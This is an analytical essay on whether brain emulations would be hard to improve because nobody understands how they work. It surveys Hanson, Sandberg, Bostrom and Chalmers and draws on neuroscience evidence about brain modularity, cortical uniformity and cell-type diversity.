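# Would the Opacity of Brain Emulations Slow Their Self-Improvement?

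## What copying a brain without understanding it involves

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making a machine intelligence by copying an existing brain instead of designing a mind. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the basic procedure as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and turning the scan into software so close to the original that it acts much as the original did. The finished model is also called an emulation, or an "em" by the economist Robin Hanson, who has written about the idea since the 1990s. An emulation of a human would think and behave as that person would, with the same memories, skills and habits.

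The term comes from computer science, where a simulation reproduces a system's outward results and an emulation also reproduces their inner causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none, because the copied structure would include any trace the memory had left. The emulation need not have exactly the same thoughts as the original. Brains are noisy and very likely chaotic, so the two would diverge, and Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done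 under the same noise.

### Three ingredients

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told the science journalist Horgan that emulation needs three technologies, none of them good enough yet: brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, models of how each kind of brain cell processes signals, and cheap computers.

The scan records what is particular to one person, chiefly which neurons connect to which, and through what kinds of synapse (a junction where one neuron signals to another). Present methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph each section under a microscope, and use software to trace every fibre from one section to the next. The thinnest fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the experts whom Sandberg and Bostrom consulted thought that a scan would have to resolve details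 of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres over the whole brain.

A scan records a brain at a single moment. The cell models describe how it changes over time, with a rule for how each type of neuron responds to incoming signals and how its connections strengthen or weaken with use. These rules are general, so researchers could work them out from other brains, including animal brains, and then apply them to the scanned person's brain. The computer has to hold the whole model in memory and update it fast enough to be useful. Zanichelli and colleagues find that, for brains the size of a mammal's, memory and the speed of the links between processors are now tighter hardware limits than raw calculating power.

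Researchers don't yet know how detailed the copy has to be. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, from high-level modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most of their experts chose levels four to six. Level four is a network of neurons that fire in spikes, with the changing state of each synapse; level six adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals in each small compartment of a cell. The approach assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level, a simple summary can replace the fine detail without changing what happens above it. They concede that emulation is not feasible if brains have no such level.

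The choice of level also determines how much the builders must understand. To model a brain coarsely, they have to know what each region computes, because they are replacing its details with a summary of what those details do. A finer model relies mostly on physics and chemistry, which they know better, but the computing power required rises steeply. In this respect, emulation substitutes computing power for insight. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the first emulations may have to be more detailed than later ones, since nobody will yet know from experience which details can be left out. If so, the earliest emulations would also be the ones their makers understood least.

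### Knowing the parts but not the whole

The plan depends on the claim that a builder doesn't need a theory of how the brain thinks. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, a database of the low-level facts about the brain and the local rules for how it changes from one moment to the next should be enough. They distinguish knowing how a patch of cortex is arranged and how it responds to signals from knowing why it is arranged that way. Someone could know all of the first and little of the second. Suppose, to take their example, that the brain binds features into a single concept through rhythmic activity across many neurons. A correct model of the neurons and their connections would produce the rhythm even if the programmers had never heard of it.

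Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared copying a brain without understanding it to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine without rewriting it. He noted that a programmer who understands the language a program is written in can port it without understanding the program itself. In the interview with Horgan, he gave the example of a useful program that runs only on an old computer. One approach is to watch the program, guess how it works, and write a new one that does the same job, which corresponds to designing an AI. The other is to write an emulator, software that makes a new computer look like the old one to the program. "You can do this without understanding how the old software works," Hanson said. In this comparison, the old computer is the living brain tissue and the old program is the mind.

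The comparison is a good one, but it makes brain emulation look a little easier than it is. A programmer emulating an old computer can look up what each instruction does in a manual. Neuroscientists have to discover the equivalent by experiment, and they have to decide which of a cell's thousands of chemical details count as "instructions". Sandberg and Bostrom accept that this takes some knowledge of function. Researchers need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and they need some understanding of higher-level brain activity to check whether a model is working. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that when emulation succeeds, researchers will have a broad understanding of many low-level processes but will still be far from fully understanding thought.

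A system is opaque, in the sense used here, if people can copy and run it but nobody can explain how its parts produce its abilities. Opacity is a matter of degree, and a system can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret and its engineers can access every part. The engineers of an emulation could look up and change the strength of any synapse, which no surgeon can do in a biological brain, but they would not know what that strength contributed or what else the change would affect.

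The emulated mind is opaque, but the emulator, the program that runs the brain model, is ordinary software. People can write it, test it, find its faults and make it more efficient because they know what each part is meant to do. Nobody designed the emulated mind, which came from evolution and from one person's upbringing and experience. Hanson described the inherited part to Horgan as "spaghetti code", the programmers' term for a program so tangled that nobody can follow it.

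Better engineering of a brain emulator would make the same mind faster or cheaper to run, but no better at mathematics. A company could be in a similar position with a payroll program from the 1970s whose original programmers are long gone. Its engineers write an emulator so that the program can run on a modern machine. They know every line of the emulator and may well make it ten times faster. But when the government introduces a new kind of tax, they cannot add it to the payroll program, because they have never known how that program calculates anything.

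### Copying, saving and speed

Software that runs a brain model can treat the model's entire state as a file, so people can do a good deal with an emulation without looking inside the mind. Hanson worked through the consequences in 1994. If the hardware makes it easy to read and write an emulated brain's state, its owner can save a backup and restart it later, on a different machine if the first has been destroyed. The owner can also send the emulation over an ordinary communication line. If a second machine loads the saved state while the original keeps running, the result is two minds that start out identical and gradually diverge as they have different experiences.

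A human lawyer takes 25 years to raise and train, but in Hanson's example an emulated contract lawyer can make a copy that is ready to practise at once. The number of such lawyers can therefore grow as fast as factories make the hardware and somebody pays for it. Emulations can also be saved, so a trained worker can start every job fresh from the same backup. Hanson also thought that emulations might wear out mentally after hundreds or thousands of years of experience, going mad or losing the ability to learn. Their owners could then restore a version saved before the decline. An experimenter who altered an emulation and disliked the result could also restore an earlier version.

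Speed is adjustable too. A computer that updates the brain model faster than biology does gives the emulation more subjective time, meaning time as the emulation experiences it, per hour of clock time. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective year passes in just under nine hours. Hanson assumed that a brain model needs 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second to run at human speed, and calculated that, with very advanced hardware, an emulation about 260 times faster than a human could have a body seven millimetres tall. It would live through a year in about a day and a half. The outside world, including ordinary computers, would seem slow to it, and a physical experiment that takes a week would feel like five years.

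Copying and acceleration multiply whatever ability the scanned person had, but they do not by themselves produce a mind that can grasp what no human can. Much of the writing on advanced AI is about that further step. Self-improvement means that machine minds work on their own design, or that of their successors, so that each gain in ability helps bring about the next. Takeoff is the period, fast or slow, in which machine intelligence goes from about human level to far above it. Engineers who design a system know at least something about why it works and how to improve it. The makers of an emulation might not know this, and the emulation might not either, since having a brain does not teach a person how it works.

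### From a 1994 article to a virtual fly

In his article, published in the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson guessed that designing an intelligent system from scratch might prove so hard that computers would match the brain's power long before anyone could program them to match its intelligence. Emulation could then come first. He expected its arrival to be abrupt, mainly because of cheap copies and the falling wages that would follow, but he did not expect the minds themselves to change much. With only a limited understanding of the brain, he wrote, "inside we would be basically the same sort of people", whatever equipment people had added on the outside. He observed that the brain had itself evolved mostly by adding new modules around old systems, which stayed largely unchanged.

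The idea got its first detailed technical treatment thirteen years later, in May 2007, when the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held a two-day workshop for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Hanson took part. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into their 2008 roadmap. They described emulation as a theoretical technology, listed the assumptions it depends on, and proposed experiments that might prove them wrong. The workshop had deliberately left social and economic consequences aside, so the roadmap covers how people might build emulations and how little they would need to understand, but doesn't forecast what would happen afterwards.

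As of late 2026, nobody has faithfully emulated any animal. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. It covers 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. In mice and humans, the largest finished pieces at that resolution are about a cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, which in the human case is less than a millionth of the brain. Simulating a brain from a map is harder than making the map. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) presented a simulated fly that walks, grooms and feeds, directed by a model of about 140,000 neurons, but the company notes that learning and hormonal changes are largely missing and that the brain model steers the body through only a handful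 of neurons. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, states that nobody has uploaded a fly, because a wiring diagram gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength and delay. Lifelike movement is weak evidence of faithful emulation. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, reports that he and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly body, trained a network to translate between the two, and got highly realistic fly walking. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists worked on the 2025 report, puts the emulation of a human brain a few decades away.

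Designed AI, which people build or train from scratch, is well ahead of brain emulation. It already does a great deal of skilled intellectual work, while no one has yet produced a convincing emulation of an insect. Hanson's guess that emulations would come first therefore looks wrong, and the question of how quickly they would improve themselves is conditional on someone building them.

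## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

According to the opacity argument, emulations would be hard to improve beyond human level because nobody understands them, so a takeoff led by them would be slow. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, each open to a different objection.

1. People can make an emulation without understanding how a brain produces thought. One objection is that the builders would learn a great deal about the brain on the way, so their emulation would not be very opaque.
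2. Nobody can raise an emulation far above human level without that understanding. The objection here is trial and error: with cheap copies and backups, experimenters could find changes that work without knowing why they work.
3. The understanding would come slowly, even after emulations exist. Against this, emulations could study their own code, at high speed and with access to every synapse.
4. Therefore, a takeoff that begins with emulations would be slow. Someone could accept all three premises and still reject this, because machine intelligence might advance without any improvement in the emulated minds. Emulations could multiply, for instance, or build a designed AI that overtakes them.

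The argument has a small gap at the start. People can build an emulation without understanding thought, but neuroscientists might work out how the brain thinks before anyone finishes scanning a human one. The first emulation would then not be opaque. Sandberg and Bostrom expected understanding to lag well behind, and they may be right, but this part of the argument is a forecast about neuroscience.

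The phrase "above human level" is harder to define. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a usable definition in *The Singularity* (2010), where "AI+" is a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He treats speed as a separate quantity, so a mind that only runs faster is no more intelligent. By this measure, an emulated physicist running at 1,000 times human speed is still at human level, however much physics it does in a week. Someone who measures output instead would put the same emulation far above human level, and would have to call premise 2 false as soon as fast hardware was available.

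"Slow" needs a comparison as well, and authors have used different ones.

### Sandberg's version and Hanson's

In *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a message to a futurist mailing list, Sandberg (2011) explained why he thought humanity was more likely to survive a transition led by emulations than one led by designed AI. He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which self-improving software advances faster than society can adapt and a single system, with one set of goals, ends up directing most of the future. He thought emulations had much less potential for this because a brain's architecture is "messy and computationally expensive". He thought making emulations more intelligent would be fairly slow, and anyone who wanted more brainpower could run more copies or run them faster. He had no doubt that people would eventually upgrade emulations a long way, since software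 is easy to experiment on, but he expected this to be slow compared with the pace of the emulations' own society.

Sandberg gives two reasons here, expense and messiness, and only messiness has to do with opacity. Expense limits how many copies anyone can run, and it falls as computers get cheaper. His standard of comparison also allows for what humans would consider a lot of change. In a society running at 1,000 times human speed, a project that takes a century of subjective time is finished in about five weeks. So Sandberg could be entirely right even if humans saw emulated minds transformed within a few months.

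He noted possible exceptions to this claim, such as enormous numbers of copies of one person, or clans of copies so closely allied that they act as one. He called the message a loose summary of two or three years of discussion at two research institutes, and he admitted that nobody had a good theory of how likely either kind of takeoff was.

Hanson's version of the claim is more about which changes are possible than how quickly they happen. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumes that because complex brains remain poorly understood, emulations "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks". The set need not be small, since he discusses what happens to wages once 1,000 useful tweaks are available. But in the book's *Introduction*, he expects almost all emulations to stay near the range of human psychological variation.

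Hanson had been more specific in a conference talk four years earlier, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012). He ruled out combining parts of different emulations, merging two copies that have diverged, and extracting the part of a mind that handles music to use it alone. An owner has to treat an emulation as "a big opaque black box" and either use it or not. He presented this as a simplification that made an early era easier to analyse, and allowed that more might become possible later. He thinks the simplification is realistic because the brain's code is tangled, which he also describes in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*. In *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), a mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Rafal Smigrodzki objected to the comparison with old software.

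Different evidence would count against Sandberg and Hanson. Sandberg would be wrong if an emulation became far more capable than any human within a few subjective years. Hanson's assumption would be wrong if anyone merged two diverged copies into one competent mind, even if that mind was no cleverer than either copy.

They also differ in how much their arguments rely on the claim. Sandberg's case for safety depends on slow improvement to keep any single mind from getting too far ahead. Hanson seems less concerned. In an online question session excerpted in *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, a reader asked him whether emulations could ever become smarter than humans. He replied that they would eventually find ways to make their brains smarter, and added, "But I'm not sure that will make much difference."

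### Whether copying brains is an extendible method

Chalmers asks what would take AI from human level to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans. His answer is an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent ones. If an extendible method produces the first human-level AI, an improved version of it should produce AI+ soon afterwards. His example of a method that produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible is biological reproduction, because having better sex does not produce more intelligent children.

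Copying brains has much the same limitation. Better copying would help at first, since a crude emulation might be confused or forgetful and a more accurate one less so. But a perfect copy of a person is exactly as intelligent as that person, so Chalmers concludes that beyond a certain point, better emulation does not produce more intelligent systems. A company could also scan cleverer people, but its emulations would then be only as intelligent as the cleverest person who agreed to a scan.

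The claim that copying is not extendible differs slightly from the opacity argument. Even if neuroscientists understood the brain perfectly, a more accurate copy would be no cleverer than the original, so copying would still not be extendible. But they could then redesign the copy, which opacity prevents them from doing.

Opacity alone does not make a mind hard to improve, because an opaque system can still come from an extendible method. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft* lists "opaque AI", which its own creators cannot see into, as a separate type of digital intelligence from both transparent AI and emulation. Chalmers expects that if machine learning produces a human-level AI, engineers will soon be able to get a more intelligent system by improving the learning algorithm or extending the learning process. They would have to understand the training procedure, but not the mind it produces.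 Emulations have the further problem that their equivalent of training was evolution followed by somebody's childhood, which engineers cannot rerun with better settings.

Chalmers thinks emulation could still lead to AI+. Emulated researchers on fast hardware, or in large groups, might create it much sooner than humans could. People might also find ways to modify emulations, or use simulated brains to learn how cognition works. He thinks a non-extendible method would probably lead to an extendible one soon. But by "soon" he means within decades, which is a very long time for a society of fast emulations, so his optimism is compatible with most of what Sandberg wrote.

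Opacity is more of a problem for the last stage of Chalmers's argument, from AI+ to AI++. This stage relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers accepts that the thesis might fail if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Opaque emulations could plausibly be such systems. If an experimenter improved an emulation's memory by luck, the emulation would remember more than any human but would not know why the change had worked or what to try next.

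### Bostrom's doubts

Sandberg had hoped that a book Bostrom was writing would set out much of this reasoning formally. In that book, *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom is less sure of the conclusion than Sandberg was. In chapter 14, he asks whether people who fear AI should promote emulation as a safer route, and he considers three supposed advantages. One is a slower takeoff, but he writes that it is "not clear why whole brain emulation should result in a slower takeoff" than AI.

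Bostrom does suggest two possible reasons, each with a "perhaps". The first is that emulation uses computing power less efficiently than AI can, so there might be less hardware overhang (spare computing power on which to run many or fast copies straight away). The second is that an AI might use all the available computing power to run one giant intellect, whereas emulations would surpass humanity only in speed and numbers. The first reason has nothing to do with opacity. The second is more relevant because it assumes that nobody improves the minds themselves, but Bostrom doesn't explain why nobody would.

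He knew that emulations might be opaque. In the same chapter he notes that copying biology may not require understanding cognition at the level of whole systems, and that knowing what a digitised human mind can do is different from knowing how it will respond to modification. He uses both points to discuss safety and draws no conclusion from them about speed.

His fourth chapter helps to explain why. There Bostrom writes the rate at which a system's intelligence *I* increases as a fraction:

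d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

*O* is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. *R* is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. In these terms, the opacity argument is that *R* is high for emulations. But a high *R* doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, because *O* may grow. Bostrom shows that if all the effort comes from the system itself, so that *O* equals *I*, and *R* stays constant, then *I* grows exponentially. If opacity made *R* ten times higher, each doubling would take ten times longer, but the growth would still be exponential. For growth to be linear, *R* would have to rise in proportion to *I*. The opacity argument therefore depends on emulations becoming harder to improve as they get smarter.

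Bostrom expects something like that eventually, but he expects improvement to get easier first. Making the first human emulation requires enormous advances in scanning, while enhancing an existing one is "essentially a software problem" that he thinks could turn out to be much easier. Recalcitrance would therefore drop when the first emulation works. It would rise again once programmers had removed the worst inefficiencies and tested the most promising variations, and it might also rise if emulations or their human supporters won laws against some experiments. He thinks a fast or medium takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but he also writes that nobody knows how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level emulation or AI, so he leaves premise 2 open.

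The researcher Katja Grace summarised the chapter on emulation for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 27* (2015). She also found it unclear why an emulation takeoff would be slower, and added that there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress with emulations, which might make their transition the faster one. A plausible reason is that a nearly working emulation is worth very little, while a working one can do any job the original person could do. That would make the arrival of emulations sudden but would not make them easier to improve afterwards, so someone could agree with Grace about the arrival and still accept the opacity argument.

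### Four kinds of improvement

Part of the disagreement comes from using "improvement" for several different things. They require different amounts of understanding, so opacity affects them differently.

| Kind of improvement | Example | What engineers have to understand | Effect of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or faster copies | Running one engineer as 1,000 copies, or at 1,000 times human speed | Computer hardware | None |
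| A cheaper emulator | Replacing a detailed cell model with a simpler one that gives the same output | How neurons process signals | Little |
| Tweaks | Adding neurons to one area of the cortex | How to make the change and measure the result | Engineers have to search blindly |
| Redesign | Merging two diverged copies into one mind | What the parts of the mind do | Blocks it while it lasts |

Making more copies and faster copies mainly takes money. Bostrom estimates that in the short run, doubling the funding buys about twice as many computers, which can run twice as many copies. But emulations inherit human memory, so a fast emulation that read a whole library would gain little if it forgot the beginning before it reached the end. Bostrom thinks that emulations might need changes to their architecture before they could learn without limit, in which case making full use of their speed would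 run into the same obstacle as redesign.

An emulator that needs less computing power leaves more for running extra copies or running them faster. Programmers could optimise the code or look for simpler models of single neurons and small networks, and compare each one's outputs with the original's. Bostrom points out that if scanning was the last technology to be ready and computing power was plentiful, the developers might have paid little attention to efficiency, so there could be easy efficiency gains left. Opacity becomes a problem only when programmers try to simplify larger parts of the brain.

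Tweaks are the disputed case. Bostrom gives the example of programmers increasing the number of neurons in different cortical areas to see how performance changes. They would need a reliable test of performance and a mind that still works after the change, but not a theory of what the extra neurons do. If tweaks can take an emulation far beyond the cleverest human, premise 2 is false, but if the gains run out after a modest improvement, premise 2 is close to true and Hanson's description of the tweaks as a limited set is fair.

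Redesign is the only kind of self-improvement that opacity rules out completely. But Bostrom writes that a fundamental reorganisation of an emulation's architecture "takes us off the emulation path and into AI territory". If a redesigned emulation counts as AI, then the claim that emulations cannot be redesigned is partly true by definition, and nobody could test it. A testable version would count any mind descended from a brain scan as an emulation, however much people have changed it since.

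### Slow minds and a fast economy

Emulated minds could improve slowly while their economy grows quickly, and the most common mistake about the opacity argument is to assume otherwise. Hanson thinks that emulated minds would change little during the era he describes, but that their economy might double every month or so. Today's world economy grows by a little under 5% a year, so it takes about 15 years to double. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year.

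His reason is that factories could turn out emulated workers, like the contract lawyers of his 1994 example, as fast as they make hardware. Today, extra machines are of limited use without more people to work with them. In his 2012 talk, Hanson gave the example that a person with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than a person with 500. With emulations, the numbers of workers and machines can double together, and output can double with them, without any worker having to be cleverer than the last. Hanson bases his estimate on how long today's factories would take to produce their own mass in new equipment, and on how growth accelerated with the arrival of farming and then industry.

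He even treats the idea that faster minds would greatly speed up growth as a myth. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so one emulation at 1,000 times human speed needs about as much hardware as 1,000 at normal speed. Sandberg, whose 2011 message is the other main statement of the opacity argument, agrees about the economy. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he calls labour that people can copy "economic plutonium" and expects radical growth whether the workers are emulations or designed AI.

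The two rates are linked, however, because fast growth would tend to shorten the period in which minds remain opaque. An economy that doubles every month can soon pay for far more brain research than any government pays for now, and emulated scientists could carry it out. Hanson suggests that the early emulation era might last only a year or two before something stranger replaces it, though an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as one or two thousand years.

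## Judging how far brain structure resists deliberate change

The second premise of the opacity argument is that nobody can raise an emulation far above human level without understanding it. This premise assumes that brains are too tangled to re-engineer. Hanson defends the assumption by comparing brains with software, drawing on four ideas programmers use to describe how easy a program is to change.

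### What makes a program hard to change

A program is modular if its parts depend on one another as little as possible. The part of an online shop's software that calculates postage may need only a parcel's weight and destination, so a programmer can rewrite it for new postal rates and leave the rest alone. If that part also alters the contents of the customer's basket, rewriting it can break the checkout.

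Abstraction means replacing several similar pieces of code with one general piece. If a shop's software calculates tax separately for books, food and clothes, a programmer has to correct it in three places when the rounding rule changes. A single shared calculation needs only one correction, but a mistake in it makes the tax wrong on all three kinds of goods.

Programmers write and read source code, which has meaningful names and comments. A compiler translates it into object code, the long string of numbers that the machine runs, and drops the names and comments. A 10% discount might have its own labelled line in the source code, but in the object code it is one number among millions, and the compiler may have merged it with others. Hanson points out in *How Does Brain Code Differ?* that programmers who change a program usually edit the source and compile it again rather than try to edit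 the object code.

Software rot is the loss of flexibility in a program that people keep adapting. For example, a hotel's booking system might get a patch for a second hotel, then an exception for foreign guests, then a further exception for some of those guests. Eventually every change breaks something and the owner pays for a new system. Programmers can delay this by refactoring, or reorganising the code without changing what it does.

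### Hanson's account of brain code

Hanson thinks brains are less modular than the programs people write because space in brains was scarce. Programmers have plenty of memory, so they can write each new function from scratch, and the result tends to be modular but not very well organised. Brain tissue takes up room and burns energy, and since brains don't separate software from hardware, a limit on tissue was also a limit on code. Brains could gain a new ability only by adding tissue, losing an old ability, or arranging existing tissue more efficiently. Efficient arrangements accumulated over a very long time, so in Hanson's view brain code is compact, general and closely integrated, and few of its parts do anything useful alone.

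Brains also lack the separation between data and program that programmers rely on. A computer stores the figures in a spreadsheet apart from the program that adds them up, so a programmer can change one without changing the other. In a brain, the same synapses store what a person has learned and do the processing. An engineer who adjusts them to improve someone's reasoning may also alter what that person knows.

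This account fits some familiar facts about brains, but it is a hypothesis. Hanson proposed testing it on code written by other programs, which should be even more modular than code written by people and should rot even faster, but he had not found the data. A positive result would support his theory of where modularity comes from, but it would not measure how modular brains are. In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, the writer Timothy Lee argues more simply that engineers want systems that are easy to reason about, while natural selection does not select for that quality. Lee was arguing that brains may be hard to emulate at all, but the point applies at least as well to editing them.

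Hanson called the brain spaghetti code when he spoke to Horgan, yet in this essay he calls it better organised than human software. Both can be true if the organisation helps the code run without making it easier to read. A compressed file, for example, is highly organised, but changing one number in the middle can turn everything after it into nonsense.

Still, the two descriptions suggest different prospects for improvement. Most changes to a tangled brain will break something, but if the brain contains good abstractions, one change to a shared part could improve many abilities at once. Hanson himself writes that abstraction makes efforts to modify a system go further. He also sees little sign of rot in the older, evolved parts of the brain, despite the enormous number of changes they have gone through. So the essay gives stronger support to the claim that brains are hard to take apart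 than to the claim that they are hard to improve.

### The argument with Smigrodzki

Hanson and Smigrodzki argued about this on a mailing list in March 2016. Hanson said that even 100 MB of code can hold a great deal of complexity, and that if it is tangled, undocumented object code, it could take a very long time to understand.

Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, thought this description fit only part of the brain. He wrote that the midbrain and the structures below it are spaghetti-like and fixed in detail by the genes. But he thought the cortex, the folded outer layer that does most of our thinking, was highly modular and probably ran one fairly uniform learning algorithm throughout. Most of its complexity would then come from learning. He compared it to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo's learning algorithm is far shorter than a description of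 the network it produced after millions of games.

Hanson replied that some parts of the brain may be simple, and may even fill most of it, but a few small parts could still take a long time to replace. In *How Good 99% Brains?*, he distinguishes the amount of code in a part from the resources it uses. A video player uses most of its computing power on a short routine that decodes pictures, while its menus and settings need far more code but hardly any power. He argues that brain volume measures resources, so the quarter of the volume that is easiest to understand might contain 1% of the brain's code or less. Someone who understood 99% of the volume might still be a long way from building a working substitute.

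Smigrodzki accepted that reasoning but denied that it mattered. He had spent a few years on a failed search for genes that wire one part of the brain, so he knew how slow it is to work out what genes do there. But he wrote that the genetically complicated parts of the brain deal with things like the gut and aren't needed for rocket science.

When asked, Smigrodzki gave five kinds of evidence that a model of the cortex would be enough. Damage to the cortex removes specific higher abilities, such as arithmetic or recognising objects. Brain imaging locates thinking mostly in the cortex. The brainstem varies little among primates apart from its size, while the cortex varies a lot. Humans differ from other primates more in the genes that shape the cortex than in those that affect only the brainstem. Finally, robotics companies had already reproduced walking and handling objects with what he assumed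 were task-specific programs, while higher abilities were coming from large learning networks.

He also gave two exceptions. A large injury to the brainstem causes unconsciousness, which he compared to cutting a computer's power supply. Large injuries to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, impair thinking in general in adults. He wrote that people born without a cerebellum think more or less normally, which he took to mean that the cortex can adapt. But an emulation copies an adult brain, so the finding about adults is the relevant one.

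Both men were arguing mainly about whether people could build AI from an understanding of the brain. Hanson's small stubborn parts are a serious problem for that project, but they matter less for improving an emulation. A scan copies the brainstem along with everything else, so engineers could leave it alone and work on the cortex. The stubborn parts would slow the engineers only if those parts limited what a better cortex could do.

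Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, three researchers on brains and computation, think that the basal ganglia and thalamus, which lie beneath the cortex, help to route information between cortical areas during step-by-step thought. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that a single task may use many modules, so improving one does little for the whole. If a task passes through 20 modules that each take equally long, making one instantaneous saves only 5% of the time.

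The two returned to the subject in June. Smigrodzki pointed to brain-machine interfaces, in which a few hundred electrodes and some software bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb. He took this as evidence that engineers can already divide the brain into useful parts. Hanson answered that one such case does not make the brain more modular than ordinary software. He asked how hard it would be to extract one general financial program from dozens of old ones that do similar jobs and are available only as object code. When Smigrodzki objected that brains organise themselves by learning, Hanson replied that old statistical programs also learn from data and would be just as hard to combine. I think Hanson's argument is stronger, at least as far as the electrodes go, because they tap signals close to the muscles, where a brain has to produce a fairly simple output.

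### How uniform the cortex is

Smigrodzki's idea of a uniform algorithm goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. According to the summary in *How uniform is the neocortex?*, Mountcastle saw the same layers, cell types and connections throughout the cortex and concluded that every region performs the same operation. On this view, a visual area processes vision because of what it connects to.

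The best-known evidence that cortex can adapt to a new kind of input comes from experiments in which Sur and collaborators redirected visual input to the auditory cortex of animals, which then processed it. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, give reasons for caution. The experiments involved only primary sensory areas, which may resemble one another more than they resemble the rest of the cortex. The rewired area kept some of its auditory features, and the resulting vision had defects. They knew of no one who had successfully redirected visual input to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and working memory.

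Some researchers suggest that the cortex contains a variety of building blocks, with different circuits for recognising patterns, holding items in memory and putting actions in order. Some anatomical evidence supports this. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, have up to 23 times as many spines (the small bumps that receive most excitatory signals) in prefrontal cortex as in primary visual cortex. *Distribution of calbindin-positive neurons across areas and layers* reports that the density of one group of neurons varies about sixfold across the cortex of marmosets (small monkeys).

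The most direct recent comparison is by Feyerabend, Pommer and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic neuronal diversity as a substrate for cortical area specialization*. They sorted 483 neurons from slices of marmoset visual and prefrontal cortex into three broad classes and compared the two areas. Excitatory neurons needed a median current of 85 picoamperes to fire in prefrontal cortex and 25 in visual cortex. Fast-spiking inhibitory neurons showed the opposite pattern, needing 77.5 in prefrontal cortex and 175 in visual cortex. These differences are evidence against a strictly uniform cortex, in which neurons of the same class would behave the same way in both areas.

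Yet these are differences of degree within the same classes, and one learning algorithm could run with different settings in different areas. *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power* reports a layered pattern of electrical activity that recurs across primate cortex. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) takes the middle position that the cortex reuses certain circuit patterns but does not copy one circuit everywhere. Marblestone himself, in Open Philanthropy's *A lightly-edited email conversation*, calls it an open question whether a small number of algorithms would suffice, and warns that present maps may be too coarse to show specialised wiring. Nobody has a good measure of expert opinion. *Survey on cortical uniformity* received six replies from the 135 neuroscientists contacted.

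### What the cell counts add

Later evidence supports Smigrodzki's other claim, that the lower brain is more complicated than the cortex. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sorted about four million mouse brain cells by which genes were active in them and found 5,322 types. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most types, while the cerebral cortex and related structures had an intermediate number, although they take up 4 to 15 times as much space as any other major division of the brain. A second mouse atlas, *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, also shows the greatest variety in the midbrain.

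*Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain* (2023) identifies 461 groups of cells and 3,313 subgroups in brain tissue from three donors, with high diversity among neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain. Kimberly Siletti, one of the researchers, said in Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) that the variety in the brainstem had surprised them a little and probably reflected the complexity of its circuits.

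The number of cell types in a brain is a poor measure of how hard the brain would be to edit. The total depends on how finely researchers divide the data, and mouse cells that form thousands of types at the finest level form only 34 classes at the coarsest. Cells that use different genes may also do the same job. The New York Times (2023) reported that researchers knew little about what the newly discovered human cells do. For Hanson's argument, that ignorance matters more than the count. The builders of an emulation would have to learn how each important type responds to signals, but they could do that without learning what it contributes to thought.

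### The size of the genome and the step from chimpanzees

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits, which makes the whole genome roughly 750 MB. An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100,000 GB, more than 100,000 times as much. Genes therefore cannot specify every synapse separately. Smigrodzki is right that most of the detail in a brain must come from other sources, such as learning or chance during growth.

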